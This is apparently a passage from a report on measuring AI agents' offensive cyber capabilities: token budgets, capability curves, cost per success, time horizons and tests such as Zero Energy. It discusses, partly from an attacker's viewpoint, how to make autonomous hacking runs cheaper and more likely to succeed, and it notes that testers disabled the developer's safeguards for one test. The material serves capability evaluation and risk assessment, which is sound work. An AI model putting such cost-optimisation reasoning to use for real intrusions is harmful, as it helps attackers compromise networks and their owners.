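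These baselines show how much the model contributes on average. To judge a particular success, the tester has to find out how the agent reached it. Harding and Sharadin recount that BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude cues such as shared words. It did worse when those cues gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 did well on a set of questions about cause and effect that it had largely memorised. A rare success, like a high score, can therefore come from a shortcut or from memory.

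Trajectories, the records of a model's runs, help to distinguish these cases. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that trajectories contain information about a model's capability even on benchmarks where scores are too high to separate the best models. When judges compared trajectories in pairs, useful information appeared throughout, so testers should keep the whole trajectory. In some domains, the reasoning and tool use were informative but the model's messages were not. A tester reading the trajectory of a successful break-in can check whether the agent identified the flaw before exploiting it or tried commands until one happened to work.

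An evaluator can also restart the agent from different points in the successful run. Suppose it succeeds 0.1% of the time from the beginning, but 80% of the time once it has chosen to examine a particular file. The agent was lucky to choose that file, but it is skilled at turning the file's flaw into an exploit. An attacker can remove most of the luck by assigning a different file to each attempt, as Carlini and colleagues did. If the chance of success stays tiny until the last command, the successful run was probably an accident.

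The tester can also check a success by changing the target. Renaming variables or moving the flaw to another file shouldn't matter to an agent that understands the flaw. Repairing the flaw should stop a genuine exploit from working. If the agent still reports success after the repair, or the verifier still accepts the exploit, the tester should recheck the original result.

### Whether the distinction matters for misuse

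Someone worried about misuse might think it doesn't matter whether a rare success shows a capability, since a thief who finds an exploit by luck can still steal a database. Harding and Sharadin leave room for this view. They distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it, and note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create malware itself. They also suggest that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, it may be concerning if the model does it in even one situation.

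This is right about the harm from a given attack, and a tester should not dismiss a working exploit because the agent found it by accident. But testers also have to predict attacks that haven't happened yet, so they need to know why the agent succeeded. A memorised exploit may work only on one old version of a program, while skill at finding flaws can work on software that no one has tested. And if a fuzzer finds the same flaw for the same price, withholding the model won't prevent the attack.

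Why a rare success happened also affects what further training could do. If an agent occasionally finds an exploit by sound reasoning, a developer can collect those runs and train on them, and so can an attacker if the weights are public. One such success in 1,000 attempts may be an early sign of an ability that the next version will have reliably, though Zhou's results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning could also make the model lose it. Training on a lucky guess at a four-digit code wouldn't help, because the next lock has a different code.

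## What larger token budgets reveal

An agent may be making good progress on a task when its token budget runs out. Repeating the run with the same budget won't help much if every run stops too early. In cyber tests, extra tokens used to make little difference to the results, because most models lost track of what they had done, or couldn't recover from a mistake, long before they reached the limit.

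AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes how that changed with models released in November 2025. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per run on part of its private set of hacking exercises. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps in which the agent acts and gets a response) on its own exercises. Recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's exercises only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

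In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of the same size takes a much larger increase in tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points for 25 times the budget. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

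Even at the 50-million-token limit, a single run cost AISI only about $10 on average and never more than $60, so most of the expense comes from repeating many tasks several times. AISI made too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and it couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the software around the model. But older models gained less with the same type of software, so the ability to use a large budget seems to depend on the model.

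### Extending the test beyond hacking

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues examined whether the same thing happens in other fields. In their main experiment, they tested three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added existing AISI results for 71 hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and for The Last Ones, with up to 100 million. This brought the total to 12 models, but only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were run on all seven tests.

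Each model made five runs at every task, or ten in the main experiment: five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right and five without. These budgets far exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so when the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model wrote.

McFadyen and colleagues had difficulty finding out what token budget testers normally use, because 42 of the 61 published test descriptions they collected for these benchmarks gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they checked how many tokens their own agents had used when the agents reached the published limits on time or turns.

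| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
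| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

To draw a capability curve, they recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. With N runs, the curve's height at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ s<sub>i</sub> · 1(κ<sub>i</sub> ≤ t)

Here s<sub>i</sub> is 1 if run i ever submits a right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and κ<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens the run had used by then. The last factor is 1 if the success came within the budget and 0 otherwise. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, s<sub>i</sub> is the run's best score. If three of five runs succeed, after 400,000, 2 million and 8 million tokens, the curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million.

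This method needs only one set of long runs, because the results for smaller budgets come from the same records. It assumes an agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

### When a curve counts as flat

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget before the limit, which they call the cap:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2

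The growth rate g is the gain from the last doubling of tokens, converted into percentage points per tenfold increase. The paper calls growth weak if g is below 1. Since log<sub>10</sub> 2 is about 0.3, this means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

By this rule, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the hacking exercises were still improving at the limit. So were three of the five models that tried The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get any further, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. On HealthBench, all six curves went flat within the usual 16,000 tokens.

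The rule is less reliable for small benchmarks. A model has only 60 runs on FrontierMath, five for each of 12 problems, so a single success in the last doubling adds 1.7 points and pushes g above 5. A FrontierMath curve therefore counts as flat only if no run succeeded in the last doubling, which can easily happen by chance. On the benchmarks with 100 tasks, a curve counts as flat unless at least two of the 500 runs succeeded in the last doubling.

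### Why some benchmarks gain and others don't

Part of the difference comes from the starting budgets. Testers already give agents large budgets on SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, and the study less than doubled them. It raised the FrontierMath budget tenfold and the budget for Humanity's Last Exam almost eightyfold. In a later analysis, AISI found that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Software repair does need a lot of tokens, but testers usually provide most of them already.

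The starting point can't explain the result on HealthBench, where a more than 600-fold increase in budget brought almost no gain. Extra tokens help an agent that can find out it is wrong. For example, an agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try something else. On HealthBench, the model answers a medical question without tools, and a grader scores the reply against criteria written by doctors. The model can't see these criteria or work out what they are by thinking for longer.

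Most of the HealthBench budget also went unused. To save money, the software ended a run when the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended this way, as did 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro. A larger budget couldn't have changed those runs. TerminalBench agents kept working longer, and about a third of their runs without feedback used up the whole budget.

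On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the benefit of resubmitting, compared with three or four on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent with that many tries could have answered by elimination.

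The FrontierMath gain is the least certain of the large gains. It averaged 11.7 points, with a spread of 11 points across models, and is based on only 12 problems. These problems are public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple type of agent software throughout, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what extra tokens can do. A flat curve could rise again with better tools. They mention this possibility for HealthBench in particular, where the curve might also be flat because the model lacks medical knowledge or the grader doesn't give better answers higher scores.

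### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that its predecessor couldn't, because it solves the same tasks more often, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. One success doesn't count, because it may be luck.
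- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over the tasks within the model's reach.
- Efficiency is the typical number of output tokens in a successful run, again only for tasks within reach.

They then estimated how each one changed with a model's release date. Converted into differences between the oldest and the newest model, for a task of average difficulty, the results are roughly these:

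| Benchmark | Reach (percentage points) | Reliability (percentage points) | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| AISI's hacking exercises | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

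McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking exercises, the gains in reach were largest on the harder tasks.

Hacking is a partial exception, because efficiency also improved greatly there. Newer models solve harder exercises, which take more tokens, so comparing token use across all solved exercises could mislead. On the 27 exercises that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest. That change alone gives an attacker with a fixed budget more than twice as many successful runs.

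Reach and reliability are harder to separate in practice than by definition. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving an exercise in each run. It will succeed at least twice in five runs only 8% of the time, so the exercise will nearly always count as out of reach. If the next model has a 50% chance, the exercise will count as within reach 81% of the time. The table would show a gain in reach, although the old model could already solve the exercise. Some of the apparent growth in reach may therefore be the sharpening of existing abilities that Yue and colleagues described. The two-success rule also leaves out rare successes, which an attacker with a good verifier can use.

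Average scores also hide some losses. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### One long run or ten short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can spend them all on one run or divide them among ten runs of 1 million each. Let F(t) be the chance that a run succeeds within t tokens. With a total budget of B, ten short runs do better than one long one if

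1 − (1 − F(B/10))<sup>10</sup> > F(B)

If a run of 1 million tokens succeeds 5% of the time, ten such runs will succeed at least once about 40% of the time. A single run of 10 million tokens is then better only if it succeeds more often than that. But if the shorter runs don't have enough tokens to finish the task, all ten will fail. The Last Ones requires at least 30 million tokens per run, so splitting a total budget of less than 300 million into ten equal runs would be pointless.

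McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on the five main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One run with the full budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs start to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
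| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Fresh starts helped most on the two benchmarks where the model just answers a question. A few thousand or tens of thousands of tokens are enough to produce a serious answer on these, and after that, starting a new attempt helps more than extending the current one. On the other three, the agent has to explore files or work through a calculation before it can submit anything useful. A SWE-Bench Pro run needs 2 to 3 million tokens before it makes sense to split the budget across several attempts.

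The HealthBench figure may be too high because of its grader, the small model GPT-4o-mini. When McFadyen and colleagues compared its scores with those of two stronger models, they found it had scored 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high (out of 1) and 18% more than 0.2 too low. They argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average score. But pass@10 depends on the best of ten answers, so a harsh grade on one doesn't cancel a generous grade on another. If an answer fell 0.2 short of the pass mark and the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 84% of the time. The effect is smaller in practice because the errors tended to cluster on the same questions. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is much less likely to be too high, because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers there.

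On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing the budget among several runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models make better use of a long run.

A ceiling effect may be a simpler explanation for part of the trend. A model that solves 90% of the tasks in one long run can gain at most 10 percentage points from any other method, whereas a model that solves 40% can gain up to 60. This wouldn't explain why some models did worse with short runs, but the evidence for those losses is thin because FrontierMath gives 72 combinations of model and problem, and the average difference between the two methods amounts to two of them.

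### Time horizons that depend on the budget

AISI and other testers often express a model's ability as a time horizon. They estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, then find the task length at which the model succeeds with a given probability. In its July 2026 analysis, AISI used a probability of 80%. The best models had a horizon on AISI's hacking exercises of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

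AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months. A tester who used the smaller budget would therefore have underestimated the best models by about a year of progress.

The budget has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any model, and compared its token count with the time a person would need. Token counts rose steadily with human time, although individual tasks varied widely. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and hardly affects the short ones. This relationship also helps explain why success rises with the logarithm of the budget. If a benchmark has about as many tasks that need 1 to 2 million tokens as tasks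 that need 2 to 4 million, each doubling of the budget brings a similar number of additional tasks within range.

It is less clear how steeply the number of tokens needed rises with task length. AISI reports a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, which seems to mean that a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens. But AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, which suggest a much steeper rise. AISI said the detailed work behind the exponent was forthcoming.

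The budget also changes how fast the models appear to be improving. For models released in the year before the analysis, the trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Applying that difference to the earlier estimate of 4.7 months would give a doubling time of about three months, though this is only rough because the earlier estimate covers a longer period. A steeper trend makes sense if each new generation is better at using a large budget, because a test with a small budget would then miss more of the improvement each time.

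AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether a model's performance has stopped improving as the budget increases. Such a budget may be hard to find for the newest models, some of which kept improving on the hacking exercises beyond 100 million tokens.

### Evidence that more tokens don't always help

The evidence from software engineering is mixed. In March, AISI acknowledged that METR's results suggested very large budgets may not improve performance on all software tasks. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro also suggests this. But AISI also reports that a recent model, using up to 1 billion tokens on the MirrorCode benchmark, made progress that earlier models couldn't on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. MirrorCode, from the research group Epoch AI, requires a model to rebuild an existing program from scratch.

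Task length probably explains much of this disagreement. A budget of 30 million tokens doesn't help with a repair that a model can finish in 2 million, but the model can use the extra tokens on a program that takes weeks to write. The average score on a set of mostly short tasks can therefore stay nearly flat as the budget grows, even if the few long tasks would benefit greatly.

A longer run can also make the result worse. McFadyen and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on this, *Inverse scaling in test-time compute* and *LLMs get lost in multi-turn conversation*. Their own curves couldn't show such harm, because a run that has succeeded once counts as a success at every larger budget, even if the agent later changes its answer. In a separate check on the runs without feedback, they counted only the first or only the last submission of each run, and success rates fell on most benchmarks. The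 fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Success rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents kept the right answer once they had it.

The rising curve still describes the chance of success for someone who can test every submission, but a user who takes only the agent's final answer may do worse with a larger budget. A small trial by McFadyen and colleagues suggested that a model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

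### Zero Energy

By December 2026, the best models could complete much harder attacks than those in the earlier studies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones. Unlike on The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a way in, so the agents had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and a technical fault ended a twelfth.

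If each run had the same chance of success, 12 successes in a row would put that chance above 78% with 95% confidence. An attacker in the same position could therefore expect to succeed on the first or second try, so repeated attempts add little here. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that the two models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its practice networks before. Such work needs a long run because each experiment builds on the last.

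GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Its failures are censored results, so they don't show how far behind the Astra models it is.

The conditions mostly favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A configuration error gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they had no login details. Thesis9 reports that the network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, so the test didn't measure whether a model could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most real ones, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. In the next version, AISI plans to test separately how well models break in from outside and how well they move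 around once inside.

Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so their success rates don't show which is better at the task, but the length and cost of the runs do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest of 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but an attacker who budgeted only that much would usually run out of money before getting in.

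## Comparing models in tokens, money and time

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy both faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra, so it made no difference whether testers ranked the two by hours or by dollars. Often it does. Suppose that model E succeeds at a task in 20% of its attempts, each of which takes 1 million tokens, $5 and two hours. Model F is a fifth of the size and succeeds in 50% of its attempts, but each takes 10 million tokens, $15 and four hours. Dividing by the success rates gives the average amount each model uses per success:

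| Unit | Model E | Model F | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 | 2 | F |
| Tokens | 5 million | 20 million | E |
| Arithmetic operations | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | F |
| Money | $25 | $30 | E |
| Hours, one attempt at a time | 10 | 8 | F |
| Hours, 20 attempts at a time | about 2 | about 4 | E |

The better model changes with every row. (The last row comes at a price, because 20 attempts with model E cost $100 if nobody stops the others when one succeeds.)

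### What each unit leaves out

Attempts can differ greatly in cost. The ranking of models can also depend on how many attempts the tester allows, as it did with models C and D. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model ranked second among all those AISI had tested on its expert-level hacking tasks when allowed one attempt (66.7%) and first when allowed five (90.5%), although the margins of error were wide.

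Tokens are a less precise unit for comparing models than they seem, because developers use different software, called a tokenizer, to divide text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer turns a body of code into 1.3 million tokens and another's turns it into 1 million, the same token budget covers 23% less code for the first model.

Testers also have to decide which tokens to count. Agent software usually resends the whole record of the run to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps, although only 100,000 of them are new. McFadyen and colleagues counted all input, output and reasoning tokens, but some published tests limit only the output, so a limit of 1 million tokens allows a much longer run in those tests.

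Reasoning tokens make models harder to compare, because developers may charge for reasoning that they don't show. Many models have settings such as "low" and "high" for the amount of reasoning. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, set "high" to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens its settings allow. Two models on "high" may therefore have very different budgets. In 21 of the paper's 36 comparisons, the higher setting left accuracy the same or made it worse.

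Arithmetic operations measure computing directly. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per weight it uses, and many models use only some of their weights. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares two open models from OpenAI, one with 117 billion weights and one with 21 billion. The larger uses 5.1 billion per token and the smaller 3.6 billion, so the larger needs only about 1.4 times as many operations per token. Outsiders can't do this calculation for most closed models because the developers don't publish their sizes.

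The number of operations a model performs doesn't determine its price either. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, found that one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two models use about the same number of weights per token. They recommend against using dollars for scientific comparisons, because prices change and large companies can run models more cheaply, but they do recommend dollars for anyone choosing what to buy. That reasoning also applies to an attacker, who has to choose which model to pay for.

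Even the cost of a finished run can be hard to establish. Providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have stored from an earlier step. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of a call to a model as

C = (I − R − W)p<sub>I</sub> + Rp<sub>R</sub> + Wp<sub>W</sub> + Op<sub>O</sub>

Here I is the number of input tokens, of which R are read from the cache and W are written to it, O is the number of output tokens, and each p is the price of that kind of token. When this formula was applied to the logs of the 2025 leaderboard, one run with a published cost of $489 came out at $42, because the two calculations treated the cache differently.

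Prices also change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. A cut of just over a sixth would put model F ahead of model E. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a widely used index of benchmarks falls 73-fold per year at the median. A different way of averaging gave 27-fold. At those rates, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost $14 to $37 a year from now. A dollar figure therefore needs a date and a token count so that readers can update it.

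Token prices don't reflect an agent's risk of being detected. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents each of the 39 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark three times. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash both solved 76%, but the 117 runs cost $95 with Opus and $30 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figures count only the first $0.80 of each run, a cutoff applied after the runs had finished, while Opus could spend up to $2.10 per run. DeepSeek was clearly better on cost, but it made an average of 96 tool calls per run, compared with 24 for Opus, and any of those calls might set off an alarm on a monitored network.

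Elapsed time matters to an attacker who has to act before a company repairs a flaw. He can shorten a search by running attempts in parallel. A hundred one-hour attempts take about four days on one machine and an hour on a hundred machines, for the same number of tokens. He can't do this with a single long run in which each step depends on the last, but he may be able to pay for faster output. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes a mode in the company's coding tool that produces tokens 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the cost. Programmers who use the model directly can also pay half price for work that can wait.

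### Equal budgets, equal scores and whole curves

After choosing a unit, testers can give every model the same budget and compare the scores. This works well when the decision concerns a particular attacker whose budget they can estimate. But it compares only one point on each model's capability curve, and if the budget is very large, several models may solve nearly everything. METR notes that AISI had this problem with one set of hacking exercises, where success rates were too high to calculate time horizons without a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

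Evaluators can also choose a target score and compare the budgets models need to reach it, as with attempts-to-α. This still distinguishes two models that both solve every task, and it shows when an attack becomes affordable, but it can't rank models that never reach the target.

Comparing whole curves avoids having to choose a single point. In his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that single scores obscure trends that matter for safety, and proposes that developers use curves in their safety frameworks as well as in benchmarks. METR points out that an agent, like a person, might plan differently if it knew its budget, so the early part of a 50-million-token run may understate what the agent could do with a budget of 1 million. Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell their agents about the spending limit, so their curves avoid this problem but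 may miss what an agent could achieve by planning for the limit.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 show how much the choice can matter. On CyberGym, the benchmark in which an agent has to crash a flawed program, OpenAI gives scores of 79.0% and 81.8%, which suggests the newer model is only slightly better. OpenAI's system card also describes tests on 15 simulated networks, where a model passes if any of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.4 passed 11, and GPT-5.5 passed the same 11 and three more. The 11 shared passes are weak evidence of which model is better at those networks, because a model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts will pass 97% of the time, and one that succeeds in 60% will pass practically every time.

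The gap was much wider in a test by Irregular, which OpenAI reports in the same document. On 11 long attack scenarios, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 26%, while the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. Since the success rate rose by a factor of about 2.9, an average run must have cost nearly the same with both models. The test therefore comes close to comparing them at equal dollar budgets, even though OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.5. This calculation is rough, because Irregular averaged over scenarios and GPT-5.4 solved only five of them. The three tests also used different tasks, which may explain some of the contrast between their results. A tester would need both models' curves on the same tasks to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the budgets.

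### Cost per success

In December 2025, Irregular proposed cost per success as a measure for dangerous capability tests. It is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. METR notes that Erol and colleagues had already defined nearly the same quantity for ordinary problems and called it "cost-of-pass".

The result depends on when the tester stops an unsuccessful run. Let s(t) be the chance that a run succeeds before a cutoff of t, and m(t) the average amount a run spends, counting the ones that succeed early. Someone who starts again after each failure expects to spend a total of T, which is the cost of one run plus, if that run fails, the cost of starting over:

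T = m(t) + (1 − s(t))T, so T = m(t) / s(t)

Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of runs with a cap of 1 million tokens, 30% with 10 million and 40% with 50 million. The simplest calculation assumes that every run uses its full cap. The last column of the table more realistically assumes that runs stop as soon as they succeed, on average halfway between one cap and the next.

| Cap | Success rate | Tokens per success, at the full cap | Tokens per success, with early stopping |
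|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 100 million | about 100 million |
| 10 million | 30% | 33 million | about 29 million |
| 50 million | 40% | 125 million | about 87 million |

A cap of 1 million tokens ends nearly all runs too early, and a cap of 50 million wastes tokens on runs that have gone wrong. A run that hasn't succeeded after 10 million tokens has about a 14% chance of succeeding within the next 40 million. Using those 40 million tokens for four new runs of 10 million each would give a 76% chance of at least one success.

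AISI, working with Irregular, recommends calculating cost per success at several budget caps and finding the lowest. On the difficult challenges they examined, cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew, as in the table. A tester who looks only at a very high or very low cap will overestimate the attack's cost.

The cap with the lowest cost per success across a set of tasks may be wrong for the hardest ones, though. The extra ten percentage points at 50 million tokens might come from a few tasks that no run can finish in 10 million. The cost per success on those tasks is infinite with the lower cap. Testers therefore need to look for the lowest cost per success on each important task separately.

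Irregular's own figures for two challenges show how the measure changes the impression that a low success rate gives:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average run | Average successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved, because many criminals can afford these sums. The second challenge may cost even less to solve. Successful runs cost far less than the average run, so most of the money went on failures that continued to the limit of 1,000 steps. If every success came before a run had spent $10, stopping all runs at $10 would reduce the cost per success to at most $240.

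These estimates can be very uncertain when successes are rare. If a 1.7% success rate came from one success in 60 runs, for example, the 95% range for the cost per success would be about $43 to $9,000. Irregular regards a challenge with no successes as a likely limit of the model's capability, but 60 failures at $3.81 each wouldn't rule out a cost per success as low as $78. Irregular does advise testers to report how much they spent before giving up, since a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

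Testers don't always calculate the cost per successful run in the same way. In the Cybench comparison, it was $1.06 with Opus and $0.34 with DeepSeek. Kassianik and colleagues give figures about three times as high, apparently because they divide the cost of all three rounds by the number of successes in an average round.

### Leaderboards that publish costs

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a competition based on visual puzzles, plots each system's score against its cost per task. In December 2024, it reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Either score alone would have misrepresented the model's performance.

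Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper shows what can go wrong when nobody reports costs. They re-tested three programming agents designed to debug code, explore alternatives or reflect on mistakes, using the HumanEval problems. For comparison, they simply asked GPT-4 for a new program, up to five times, whenever one failed the example tests supplied with the problem, and raised the temperature slightly each time.

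This simple method was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times more. Researchers had credited the elaborate designs with gains that a few retries could also produce. But HumanEval problems are short, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that the designs might help more on harder tasks.

For the 2025 leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They mark a model as on the frontier if no cheaper option does as well. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens and for one when they counted dollars. The agent software also had a large effect. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and software cost $171 and another cost $1,577,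 but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

Some of the differences in accuracy along these frontiers could be chance. Srinivasan and Menzies tested each step from one agent on the frontier to the next more expensive one, and in 27 of 35 cases the data couldn't establish that the more expensive agent was more accurate. On a software repair benchmark, the leading run cost $171 and solved seven more of the 48 tasks than a run that cost $34, but even this gap of 14.6 percentage points could be chance. With so few tasks, two agents must differ on at least six, even if all the differences favour the same agent, before an ordinary statistical test can tell them apart, and on more when many pairs are compared. Most dangerous capability tests have a similar number of tasks or fewer, so a claim that one model is better value than another needs the same check.

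### Giving people and agents the same number of hours

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems. Both had the same total time, which they could split across several attempts, and only the best result counted. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents.

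The agents worked quickly but soon stopped making progress, so they benefited from splitting their time into many short attempts. People needed hours to understand a problem and then kept improving their solutions. The agents would therefore have looked superhuman in a comparison at two hours and mediocre in one at 32 hours. Those agents are long out of date, but METR's July 2026 review describes the same pattern as typical of most tasks.

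Hours are also a strange unit for comparing people with software, because an agent can read a large program in minutes and an hour of its work usually costs much less than an hour of an expert's. METR therefore prefers to compare the two in dollars. One of its measures, the expenditure horizon, is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. If the agent does better at every budget, the horizon has no finite value, and METR suggests comparing the cost of getting the same result from each.

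### Trading training for inference

A developer can improve results by using more compute in training or each time the model runs. Ruiloba Portilla estimates from published benchmark scores that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to get the same results. Earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson gave a consistent range of one to two orders of magnitude.

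His main example gives a lower figure. To score 70% on the science questions in GPQA, the best models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations needed 111,300 tokens. Those trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many (1.2 orders of magnitude). The gap is usually smaller when measured in operations, because models with less training tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token. If a tenfold increase in training compute goes equally into a larger model and more training text, the model becomes about 3.2 times as large. The smaller model would then need 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as many operations.

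The exchange rate also varies greatly between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two open OpenAI models at three levels of reasoning. The larger model had received nine times as much training compute. It gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one on a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a benchmark of customer service conversations.

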